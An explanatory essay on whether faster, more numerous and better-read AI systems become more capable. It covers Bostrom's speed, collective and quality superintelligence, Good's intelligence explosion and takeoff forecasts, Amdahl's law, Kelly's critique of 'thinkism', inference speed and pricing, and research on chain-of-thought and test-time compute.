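# Whether speed, parallel copies and more data make AI more capable, and what growth models infer about fast takeoff

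## What speed, number of copies and data have to do with capability

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program, so unlike a human mind, it can run on faster hardware and in many copies at once, and it can read more text than a person could in a lifetime. Since at least the 1960s, writers on AI have concluded that a machine that thinks as well as a person but has these advantages would be far more capable than a person. Forecasts that AI will pass quickly from human level to well beyond it usually rest on some version of this claim.

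Laid out step by step, the reasoning goes:

1. Some machine does intellectual work about as well as a competent person.
2. Its owners can afford to speed it up, copy it and give it more data.
3. The faster, more numerous and better-read machines get through more thinking per year, of the same kind that people already do.
4. Enough extra thinking of that kind produces results that no person, and no existing group of people, could have reached.
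5. So the machines are far more capable than people.

Recent trends support the second step. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) multiply three trends of the past decade. Each year, hardware has delivered about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in it has grown about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. The product, rounded down, is a tenfold annual increase in what they call effective compute. Ten more years of that would mean a ten-billion-fold increase, enough in principle to run ten billion copies of every AI system running today, which is more than the number of people alive. They treat this as a hypothetical, and they find it much harder to work out how that computation would turn into capabilities.

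Raw figures like these are easy to over-interpret. The statistician I. J. Good expected computers to reach pulse rates a million times those of the brain, but in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he still thought it fairly probable that a machine cleverer than any person would have to do many things in parallel, because the brain does. He also estimated that nobody learns more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which a computer of his day could already store. He thought the hard part was recalling the right statement when it is useful.

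The argument depends most on its fourth step, where the machines go from doing more of what people already do to doing something new. The earlier steps don't guarantee this change, but nothing rules it out, since companies routinely do things that none of their employees could do alone.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system might surpass the human intellect. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* entry summarizes the first as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence, in the EA Forum's summary, consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry describes the third as at least as fast as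 a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom compares a speed superintelligence with one person, but a collective superintelligence with every existing cognitive system, including whole companies and sciences.

AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, uses the example of a corporation to illustrate the distinction. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which no single employee can do, so it comes closest to collective superintelligence, though Bostrom reserves that term for something much more powerful. It lacks speed, because no staff, however large, will write an operating system in one minute. It also lacks quality, because ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded. The physicist example is an untested intuition, but anyone who accepts it has already rejected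 the fourth step for at least one problem.

Making a mind faster can help more than adding copies of it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. A group needs a task that can be divided, has to spend effort on communication, and cannot finish any single part faster than its members can. The guide infers that a single fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. Group members often have different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could try those approaches one after another. Groups of machines might also lose less to communication than groups of people do. Good (1962) expected machines to exchange information well enough to act as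 a single machine, whereas human committees have to rely on speech.

One objection is that a difference in quality is only a difference in speed. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step computation, given enough time and memory. Bostrom observes in a note that a person can imitate one, very slowly, by following its rules with pencil and paper. In principle, then, a person can solve any problem that a computer can, and a quality superintelligence would seem only to solve it sooner.

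*The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), suggests instead that running a mind faster may not give it new kinds of insight. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than that. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. The example does not fully answer the objection, because people, unlike dogs, can follow the rules of a Turing machine, and so may already have crossed a threshold that dogs have not.

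One participant in the discussion of the reading guide offered a better reply, suggesting that a monkey with an unlimited computer would still not get its bananas because it would not know what to program. Finding the right procedure takes a different ability from following one, and research problems seldom come with a procedure.

Time is the other difficulty. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) works through a toy case in which a program accepts exactly one string of binary digits and a searcher tries every string until it finds the right one. Each digit known in advance halves the search. As an illustration, with eighty digits and a billion tries a second, going through all the strings takes about 38 million years. Ten times the speed cuts that to just under four million years. A million times the speed cuts it to about 38 years, as does dividing the strings among a million copies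 or knowing twenty of the digits in advance. A cleverer method that reads the program and works out which string it accepts might take a second.

So the Turing-machine objection is correct for an unlimited budget, which nobody has. Sunehag judges capability at a given budget of work. He calls the performance a system can reach across such budgets "grasp", and success that takes a lot of work "grind". More computing time moves a system along the same curve of performance against work, while training can change the curve. But the toy case also shows that enough speed can make an otherwise infeasible task feasible. Speed, copies and information can replace one another at known rates in that case because the task splits perfectly and calls for no judgement, which is true of few research problems.

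### Sooner, more, or new

"More capable" can mean producing the same result sooner, more results in the same time, or results that were out of reach before. In the reading guide's comparison, a baker can likewise be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. The word "capability" is best kept for the third meaning, the range and difficulty of the tasks that a system can do at all. Efficiency is getting more useful output from each unit of computation on tasks that the system can already do.

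Whether more speed counts as more capability depends on the deadline. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes two days to compute, but a computer four times as fast would finish it in 12 hours, soon enough to be useful. Most research has no such sharp deadline, so producing a result sooner is different from being able to produce it at all.

In an invented example, a researcher has ten months to find out why a new battery loses capacity after a few hundred charges, and to propose a cure. She works entirely by reading, calculating and running quick simulations, so she never has to wait for a laboratory, as most real projects do. She suspects the coating on one electrode and works through a list of forty alternatives. None helps, because the cause is an impurity in the electrolyte, the liquid between the electrodes. To see that, she would have to connect two facts from different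 fields, and she does not.

A machine that thinks exactly as she does, but ten times as fast, would reach the end of the list after one month with the same disappointing answer. It could spend the remaining nine months on nine more batteries, and it would fix some of them, because not every battery has a hidden impurity. Or it could stay with this one, try several hundred more coatings, and perhaps begin to doubt the coating theory. Whether it would ever reach the right idea that way depends on whether a series of steps it is able to take leads there.

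Ten copies at ordinary speed can divide the list and finish it in perhaps six weeks, including the time each needs to read the same background and the time they need to compare notes afterwards. They can also work on ten batteries at once over the ten months. But every copy starts with the same suspicion about the coating, whereas ten people from ten laboratories might have included someone who had met the impurity before. The copies provide ten times the working hours but no second opinion, unless somebody gives them different instructions or reading material.

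A better researcher, working alone at ordinary speed, notices in the second month that the battery loses capacity along the same curve whichever coating she simulates. She drops the coating theory, studies the electrolyte instead and finds a fix by the fourth month. The original researcher had not found it after ten months and might not have even with ten years.

More data could also have helped the original researcher. If the answer is in a corrosion journal that battery specialists never read, a system that has read everything may find it without more speed, more copies or better judgement, provided it recalls the right article when it is needed.

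In real cases these advantages come together, so their effects are hard to separate. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to the proof, solutions can break down in finite time even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth. Sunehag reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. To learn whether the number of agents or the ability of each mattered more, researchers would need to compare the run with a single agent of the same kind, given the same total computation. Sunehag notes that a collective may outperform its members and still need more total work than one system with their combined resources, partly because the group has to organise itself.

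### Good's feedback argument and the speed of takeoff

These distinctions matter for forecasts because AI research is intellectual work. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Those activities include designing machines, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes explicit what Good left implicit, that the machines doing the designing can repeat the step, and calls the repeated process recursive self-improvement, whether a system improves its own files or builds an entirely new successor.

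Good's argument starts from a machine already well above human level. To get there from a human-level machine, he relied on a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. His reply assumes that more thinking leads to new abilities and estimates what that step would cost, but he gave no reason there for thinking that double would be enough.

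A later version of the argument doesn't require AI to have ideas that humans couldn't, only to do the same research faster. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, traces it to Ray Solomonoff and quotes a summary by Eliezer Yudkowsky, both early writers on self-improving AI. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems as able as human researchers take over the work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent speed from becoming infinite, but not to prevent a very large change.

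Speed and copies can therefore lead to new capabilities through research, even where they do not produce them directly. Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ in what he called direct reach, the tasks that each is good at by itself. He thought that their indirect reach is the same, because any of them could eventually develop the others. How long this takes depends on how fast the research goes.

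Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge called a takeoff soft if it takes years and hard if it happens in a very short time. According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it takes months or years. Growth models give results in months and years, so for them it is more practical to call a takeoff fast if it takes months or a few years.

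A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, while hardware and human labour stay fixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on software because developers can use improvements almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They describe an automated workforce that becomes larger, smarter and faster, and builds successors that enlarge it further. They estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level research for about what today's systems cost to run, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

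Chan and colleagues argue that a large speed-up is plausible by asking what would happen if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. As they say, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. But this supports a large speed-up less than it seems to, because losing researchers can slow progress far more than adding them speeds it up. A kitchen cut from ten cooks to one serves many fewer dinners, but expanding it to a hundred cooks may add hardly any. Chan and colleagues also list reasons the gain could be disappointing: discoveries get harder, extra researchers duplicate one another's work, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes take a long time.

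Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that the improvements would keep repeating. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy catches go first and later ones take longer and longer. Growth that has accelerated for decades can also flatten out. He cites a 1960 model that extrapolated the world's accelerating population growth to an infinite number of people by 2026.

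How fast takeoff could be depends on how much additional compute improves capability. Genewein and colleagues write that if each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, even tenfold growth in compute a year yields only steady progress. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially. They consider either outcome, or anything in between, possible, and add that AI systems that speed up AI research could push growth above both.

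## What faster thinking can and cannot shorten

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It works out each token from everything that came before, including the tokens it has just written, so it normally cannot start on the thousandth token until it has the 999th, however many chips it runs on. Its serial speed, or how fast it completes a chain of steps that each need the previous step's result, therefore depends largely on how many tokens it writes per second. Reading is quicker because a model can process all the words of a question at once.

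The testing company Artificial Analysis measures these speeds independently. Its *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* gives 52 tokens a second for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and 79 for Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model from Anthropic, both at their highest reasoning settings. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so Astra writes roughly 2,300 words a minute, about fifteen times as fast as people talk. Writing speed is at best a rough guide to speed of thought, since a model may need many more words than a person to reach the same conclusion. Digital components are ten million times faster than neurons, as *Superintelligence 5* notes, but a large model needs billions of operations for every token, so it writes far more slowly than the hardware's raw speed might suggest.

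### What faster output costs

Much of the time a large model takes to produce text goes to moving data. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), Er, who works for the chip maker Cerebras, explains that memory limits the speed of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. For each new token, they have to fetch the model's weights, the numbers set by training, again. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token, according to the news article *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. If each weight takes up one byte, hardware that reads 5,000 gigabytes a second could produce at most about a hundred tokens a second for one user.

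Once the hardware has fetched the model's weights, it can use them to compute the next token for several users at once. Serving more users together raises total output and makes each token cheaper, but every user waits a little longer for each token.

Developers also make the opposite trade, selling faster output at a higher price. Anthropic offers a "fast mode" that runs the same Claude Opus model up to 2.5 times as fast, with no change in quality. The cloud company Vercel, in *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, describes it as giving each request more computation. The mode cost six times the normal price when it appeared in February 2026, according to *Claude*, a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). In May, two versions of Opus later, Anthropic cut that to double the normal price, or $50 instead of $25 per million tokens written, as VentureBeat reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8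 is here with 3x cheaper fast mode*. OpenAI also charges double for fast mode on its mid-sized model, GPT-5.6 Terra. *Fast mode for API Customers* lists it at $24 per million tokens written, and *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* gives a standard price of $12.

A customer who pays double for each token and receives 2.5 times as many per second spends five times as much per hour. The same money would pay for five copies at standard speed, which together write twice as much as the fast one. At February's price, one fast copy cost as much as fifteen standard ones. The premium is worth paying when someone is waiting or when the steps must be done in order. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long tasks that the model carries out alone.

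Other chips can improve this trade-off. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip. It spreads the layers of a large model across several of these processors so that the weights never move far. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service on these chips that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast as standard, at up to 750 tokens a second. At first only selected customers could use it, and OpenAI planned to widen access as capacity grew.

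A smaller model can run faster because it has fewer weights to move. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a cut-down programming model that exceeds 1,000 tokens a second on the same hardware. The model also saves time because, by default, it makes minimal edits and does not test its code unless asked. OpenAI adds that GPUs still provide the cheapest tokens for general use.

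Speculative decoding, which DeepSeek V4 Pro offers as an option, partly gets around the rule of one token at a time. A small helper guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together, much as it does when reading text. The model gains several tokens in the time of one step if the guesses are right, but has to go back to the first mistake if any are wrong.

### Amdahl's law

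An AI agent that writes tokens 14 times as fast doesn't finish a job 14 times as fast, because it also has to search for documents, run programs and wait for the results. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture, gives the overall speedup.

Suppose a job takes time T, and a share p of that time goes on work that can be sped up by a factor s. The rest, (1 − p)T, takes as long as before, while the faster part shrinks from pT to pT/s. The new total is (1 − p)T + pT/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

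speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − p).

If a researcher spends 210 days of a 300-day project thinking and 90 waiting for experiments, p is 0.7. If she thinks 100 times faster, the 210 days shrink to 2.1 and the project takes 92.1 days, so she finishes it about 3.3 times as fast. Thinking a million times faster would save only another two days.

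| Share of time not sped up | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 12% | 4.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The 12 per cent row corresponds to a measurement by Artificial Analysis (2026), which timed AI agents on office projects such as building a financial model or preparing a board presentation. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's largest models, wrote about 139,000 tokens per task at 91 tokens a second, which takes around 25 minutes, and its tools took another 3.1 minutes. Overall, tools accounted for about 12 per cent of the time.

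If the other 88 per cent alone ran 14 times as fast, Amdahl's law would predict a speed-up of about 5.5. Er reports that Cerebras measured 5.6 when it compared GPT-5.6 Sol at Ultrafast and standard speed on GDP-Val, another collection of professional tasks. The close match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and 14 is OpenAI's maximum, not an average. Cerebras was also testing a service that runs on its own chips. Still, the result shows how a 14-fold gain in writing speed can become roughly a fivefold gain in finished work, even when the slow steps are only computer programs that take a few minutes.

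The law assumes that thinking and waiting do not overlap and that the work stays the same. A person who thinks 100 times faster could use the 90 days of waiting to do 25 years' worth of thinking, or to start other projects. Her output would then rise by more than the formula implies if she had enough laboratories, but each project would still take at least 90 days.

### Problems that double in cost

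Extra speed helps little with some problems, even when the whole job is computation. Suppose a haulier has 50 parcels of different weights and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly his lorry's limit. Each parcel can be loaded or left behind, so every extra parcel doubles the number of combinations. If a computer can try all the combinations of 50 parcels in a day, one that is 1,000 times as fast can handle about 60 in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. A computer a million times as fast can handle about 70. In general, a computer s times as fast can handle log₂ s more parcels, where log₂ s is the number of doublings needed to reach s.

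Extra speed helps much more when the work grows more slowly with the size of the problem. Multiplying two large square tables of numbers by the usual method takes eight times as much work when the tables are twice as wide, so a machine 1,000 times as fast can handle tables ten times as wide in the same time. Searching a pile of documents takes work in proportion to the size of the pile, so the same machine can search a pile 1,000 times as large.

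The haulier could also change his method. He could split his parcels into two groups of 25, list the 34 million possible totals for each group, sort both lists and look for a pair, one from each list, that adds up to the limit. The first computer would then need seconds instead of a day. He could also accept a lorry that is 99 per cent full, which is usually easy to arrange. Exponential growth in the time needed is therefore a weaker barrier than it looks, but getting past it takes a change of method or goal. For most research problems, nobody knows in advance how the time needed grows with difficulty, so nobody can tell how much harder a problem a thousandfold speed-up would solve.

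### Vinge's prisoner and his dog

Amdahl's law starts from the time a worker would have needed to finish a task, so it applies only if the worker would eventually have finished. Of two thought experiments by Vernor Vinge, one meets that condition and the other does not. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge imagines a person locked up at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. In one week of the captors' time, the prisoner has about 19,000 years to plan, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. People do escape from locked houses, so more time to think is plausibly what the prisoner needs.

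Vinge imagines a dog whose mind runs at very high speed. If a dog living an ordinary life would never arrive at a theory of gravity, making it think a million times faster would not help, because speed only shortens the time it takes to reach something the dog would eventually reach anyway.

People may do better than the dog because they can write down what they learn and build on it. But Vinge doubted that even a human mind could keep going indefinitely without growing. He thought that after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop". At a million times normal speed, a few thousand years would pass in little more than a day of outside time, though Vinge thought such a mind would last a few weeks before burning out.

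Current models run short of memory much sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a context window, the amount of text a model can work with at one time, of 1.05 million tokens. Sol's output would fill that window in 23 minutes at 750 tokens a second, or in more than five hours at standard speed. The model then has to continue from notes or summaries, and running faster does not enlarge the window.

The prisoner can plan for centuries, but he still learns about the outside world at his captors' pace. If he asks them a question and they take a minute to answer, he waits almost two years.

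### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

The writer Kevin Kelly made a general argument out of this kind of delay. His *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, responds to a scenario in which an AI smarter than any human works out how proteins fold within hours, orders some by post and has the beginnings of advanced nanotechnology two days later. Kelly accepts that such an AI is possible. His objection is to "thinkism", the belief that thinking alone solves problems. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

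1. To cure ageing or build a working fusion reactor, scientists need facts that nobody has yet.
2. Reading everything already known and reflecting on it will not supply those facts, so someone has to run experiments.
3. Many experiments take as long as the process under study, and a cell's metabolism does not speed up because the scientist thinks faster.
4. A simulation can run faster than the real thing, but scientists have to check it against the real thing, at the real thing's pace.
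5. So a smarter-than-human AI will not produce instant discoveries, not even in its first year.

The second step is too strong, because old data can contain unnoticed answers. Kelly says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. But by 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 without any new measurement of the planet.

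The rest of that story supports Kelly. Einstein's theory also predicted how far the sun bends starlight. Astronomers could test this only during a total eclipse, as they did in 1919, and faster thinking would not have made the eclipse happen sooner.

Protein folding, the example in the scenario, also provides evidence for both sides. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months or years for a single protein. Its predictions replaced a great many later experiments, but it had learned to make them from well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had worked out over about five decades.

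Kelly agrees that AI would speed up science and hopes that it will do so significantly. He rules out instant results, but his argument allows for a decade of progress in two or three years. In terms of Amdahl's law, he and those who expect rapid change disagree about the size of 1 − p, the share of the work that faster thinking does not speed up. That share is large in the fields he takes his examples from, close to zero in pure mathematics, and somewhere in between in AI research, where experiments run on computers but some take weeks.

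The main reply to Kelly is that this share is not fixed, because a fast thinker can use the waiting time to plan experiments that need less waiting. Suppose that one of 64 chemical samples is contaminated and that the test for contamination takes a day. Testing the samples one at a time may take 63 days. A better plan is to number them from 0 to 63 in binary, using six digits each, and to mix six pools. The first pool contains a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a little of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. All six pools can be tested on the same day. A positive result means that the contaminated sample has a 1 in that position, and a negative result means it has a 0, so the six results together give its number. This works only if exactly one sample is contaminated and the test can detect contamination in a mixture. No plan can give the answer in less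 than a day, because the test itself takes that long.

Simulation can remove the need for other experiments. Vinge compares it to the step from evolution to human thought. Natural selection tests every design in the real world, whereas people can ask "what if?" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that run such simulations at much higher speed to bring a change as large as the one that separates people from other animals. Kelly's fourth step limits this. Engineers who trust a simulation can reject a thousand poor designs on a computer and build only the best two, but they have to test the simulation before they can trust it, and a new kind of material or organism may behave in ways that the simulation leaves out.

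Fast thinkers can also redesign the slow steps. When OpenAI was preparing Codex-Spark, it found that the model caused only part of the delay, so its engineers rewrote the software around it and cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and the server by 80 per cent. Physical work is harder to speed up, but *Superintelligence 5* mentions that a very fast mind might cope with a slow world by being tiny, and small machines can move and react faster than large ones. A battery researcher who needs to know how a cell behaves after 500 charges might find a sign in the first 20 that predicts it, but she would have to wait for all 500 at least once to check that the sign is reliable. New equipment also takes time to build, as do factories and power stations in the wider economy.

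These measures can matter more than additional speed. In the 300-day project, thinking 100 times faster left 92 days, almost all of them spent waiting. If better planning and simulation made two-thirds of the experimental time unnecessary, the project would take about 32 days, making it nine times as fast as at the start rather than three. Halving the remaining waiting time with better equipment would cut this to 17 days, about 17.5 times as fast as at the start. Even instantaneous thought could not raise the speed-up above 20, because 15 days of waiting would remain.

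## How performance grows when a system computes for longer

A faster system can finish a job sooner or do more computation in the same time. At 750 tokens a second, a language model writes 2.7 million tokens in an hour, compared with about 190,000 at a fourteenth of that speed. Generating the extra tokens uses more test-time compute, the computation spent answering a question after training. How much the extra tokens improve the answer depends on the task and on how the model uses them.

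Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to make use of long stretches of text. During training, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training procedure strengthens the ways of writing that led to correct answers. The model learns to write a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it often checks a step or goes back to an earlier one. This lets it try several possible answers, while a model that has to answer at once gets only one try. If asked for two whole numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 91, a reasoning model might write that 9 × 11 is 99 and 8 × 12 is 96, which are both too high, and then that 7 × 13 is 91.

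### Why a chain can do what a single pass cannot

A language model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. The number of layers limits how many steps the model can do for one token when each step depends on the last. But after writing an intermediate result as a token, the model can feed it back into the bottom layer and use the whole stack again.

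Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a model with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit of T logic gates by writing out a chain of T steps. At each step, the model looks up the two values that the next gate needs, works out the gate's output and writes it down.

One test problem resembles a shell game. The model gets a list of shuffles of five cups and must output where one cup ends up. Instead of following the shuffles one by one, it could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, while the model's number of layers is fixed. If a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, any model of this kind that answers in one pass will fail on a long enough list.

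Li and colleagues trained small models on this problem from scratch. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed near 20 per cent, about what guessing among five positions would give. Models that wrote out the arrangement after every shuffle solved the problem well. To test whether the written steps had simply taught those models more, the researchers trained another group to predict the same intermediate arrangements without being able to write them down and read them back. That group did worse, especially when the models had few layers.

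Extra time alone is not enough either. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, a model wrote a row of dots as long as a worked solution, which gave it more time but stored no results. It did no better than a model that answered directly.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three freely available models from 2024 twice on the same ordinary questions. The first time, most tests allowed only 32 tokens for the answer. The second time, the models had up to 2,048 tokens for written working. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the working.

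| Test | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
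| Short programs (HumanEval) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Writing out the reasoning raised scores by at least 54 percentage points in mathematics, but by less than five on the exam and science questions, most of which ask for facts. Kurtulush had expected scores on factual questions to fall, but they did not. The models may have seen some of the science questions during training, which would leave little room for improvement. In programming, the smaller Qwen model did much worse when it wrote out its reasoning and the larger one did much better, so a model may need a certain level of skill before longer reasoning helps.

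The theorem that inspired this study guarantees failure only on questions so long that their token count has more than 10³⁴ digits, so the scores don't test it. But they show that these models usually fail to solve a school maths problem with a few steps in a single pass.

Longer chains of reasoning let models complete much longer tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, and asked them to add up the numbers for a series of those words. Each step is a lookup and an addition. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion weights, could not reliably add more than six numbers. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. Among other 2025 reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176, all with at least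 80 per cent of totals correct. Since the task gives every model the whole plan, GPT-5 did better because it carried the plan out more reliably.

### When longer reasoning stops helping

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a graph of the model's accuracy on a competition maths exam. Accuracy rose by roughly similar amounts each time the computation per question grew by the same factor. Returns on such a curve diminish quickly. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens adds 15 points, the next 15 points take another 90,000 tokens. The gains must also level off eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

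On some tasks, accuracy falls as models reason for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models trivial questions surrounded by distractions. A question might mention an apple and an orange, add several sentences about probabilities, and then ask how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when the researchers prompted it to reason at length. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on that task. In another version, the question looked like the birthday paradox, a well-known puzzle about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. Models recognised the puzzle and tried to solve it.

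A more realistic task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but were weak predictors. Giving it eight or sixteen examples of real students with their grades mostly corrected this. Without feedback, a model can convince itself of a plausible theory and spend the extra reasoning elaborating it, as the battery researcher did with the wrong idea about coatings.

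Gema and colleagues found that accuracy fell most steeply with length when models chose how long to reason. They collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On the fruit question with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 70 per cent of the time in its shortest answers and 30 per cent in its longest. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, the longest answers were also less accurate and full of second-guessing. These comparisons are harder to interpret because a model that has made a mistake may write more as a result. When the researchers set the length, results on the logic puzzles were mixed, and Opus 4 got better, then worse, then better again.

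The declines occur on a narrow range of tasks. The researchers built most of these tasks to provoke declines, and found none on standard arithmetic tests. Training can also remove the declines. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound recordings. Their performance collapsed or became erratic when they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps as well as correct answers, longer reasoning improved accuracy up to a peak of 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for unnecessary reasoning raised the peak to 77.1 per cent, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

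On very long tasks, a model's earlier mistakes can lead to new ones, because the model reads its previous answers as it works. Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals in the record of a long addition task and found that models without reasoning then made more mistakes. Larger models were just as susceptible. Qwen3 reasoning models were not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each new answer without referring to the old ones.

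A longer deadline should never hurt a system that can stop at the right time, since it can answer early. Gema and colleagues therefore partly measured a failure to stop. How much a faster machine benefits from extra thinking time depends on whether it can distinguish better answers from worse ones, which is easy for a sum and hard for a theory about students.

### Training more or thinking longer

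Developers can also use computation for training, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives an early estimate of how much training computation can replace computation during play. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing against itself and searches possible future positions before each move. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones saved the networks at many stages of training and had them play one another. On the largest board, he also varied the number of positions searched before each move from 1 to 512.

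At a given level of play, ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search. A machine fifteen times as fast could therefore match a rival with ten times the training, using the same time per move. Jones was surprised that one could so easily replace the other, because he had thought of computation during play as much cheaper than computation during training. On reflection, he reasoned that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

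Whether extra training or longer thinking uses less computation overall depends on how many questions the system answers. Suppose a model takes 1 million units of computation to train and 15 units for each answer. At Jones's rate, a developer could use 10 million units for training instead and reduce each answer to one unit. The savings would match the extra 9 million units after about 640,000 answers. For a few thousand hard research questions, longer thinking would use much less computation.

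Search can replace training only up to a point. Each network in Jones's experiment improved as its search grew, then levelled off at a level of performance that depended on its training. Hex on a small board is also an unusually simple test case, with a known perfect player to compare against, and search may not replace training at the same rate in language models. Results from OpenAI's o1 and its successors at least confirmed that more training and more computation at answer time both help.

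### People and AI agents with the same hours

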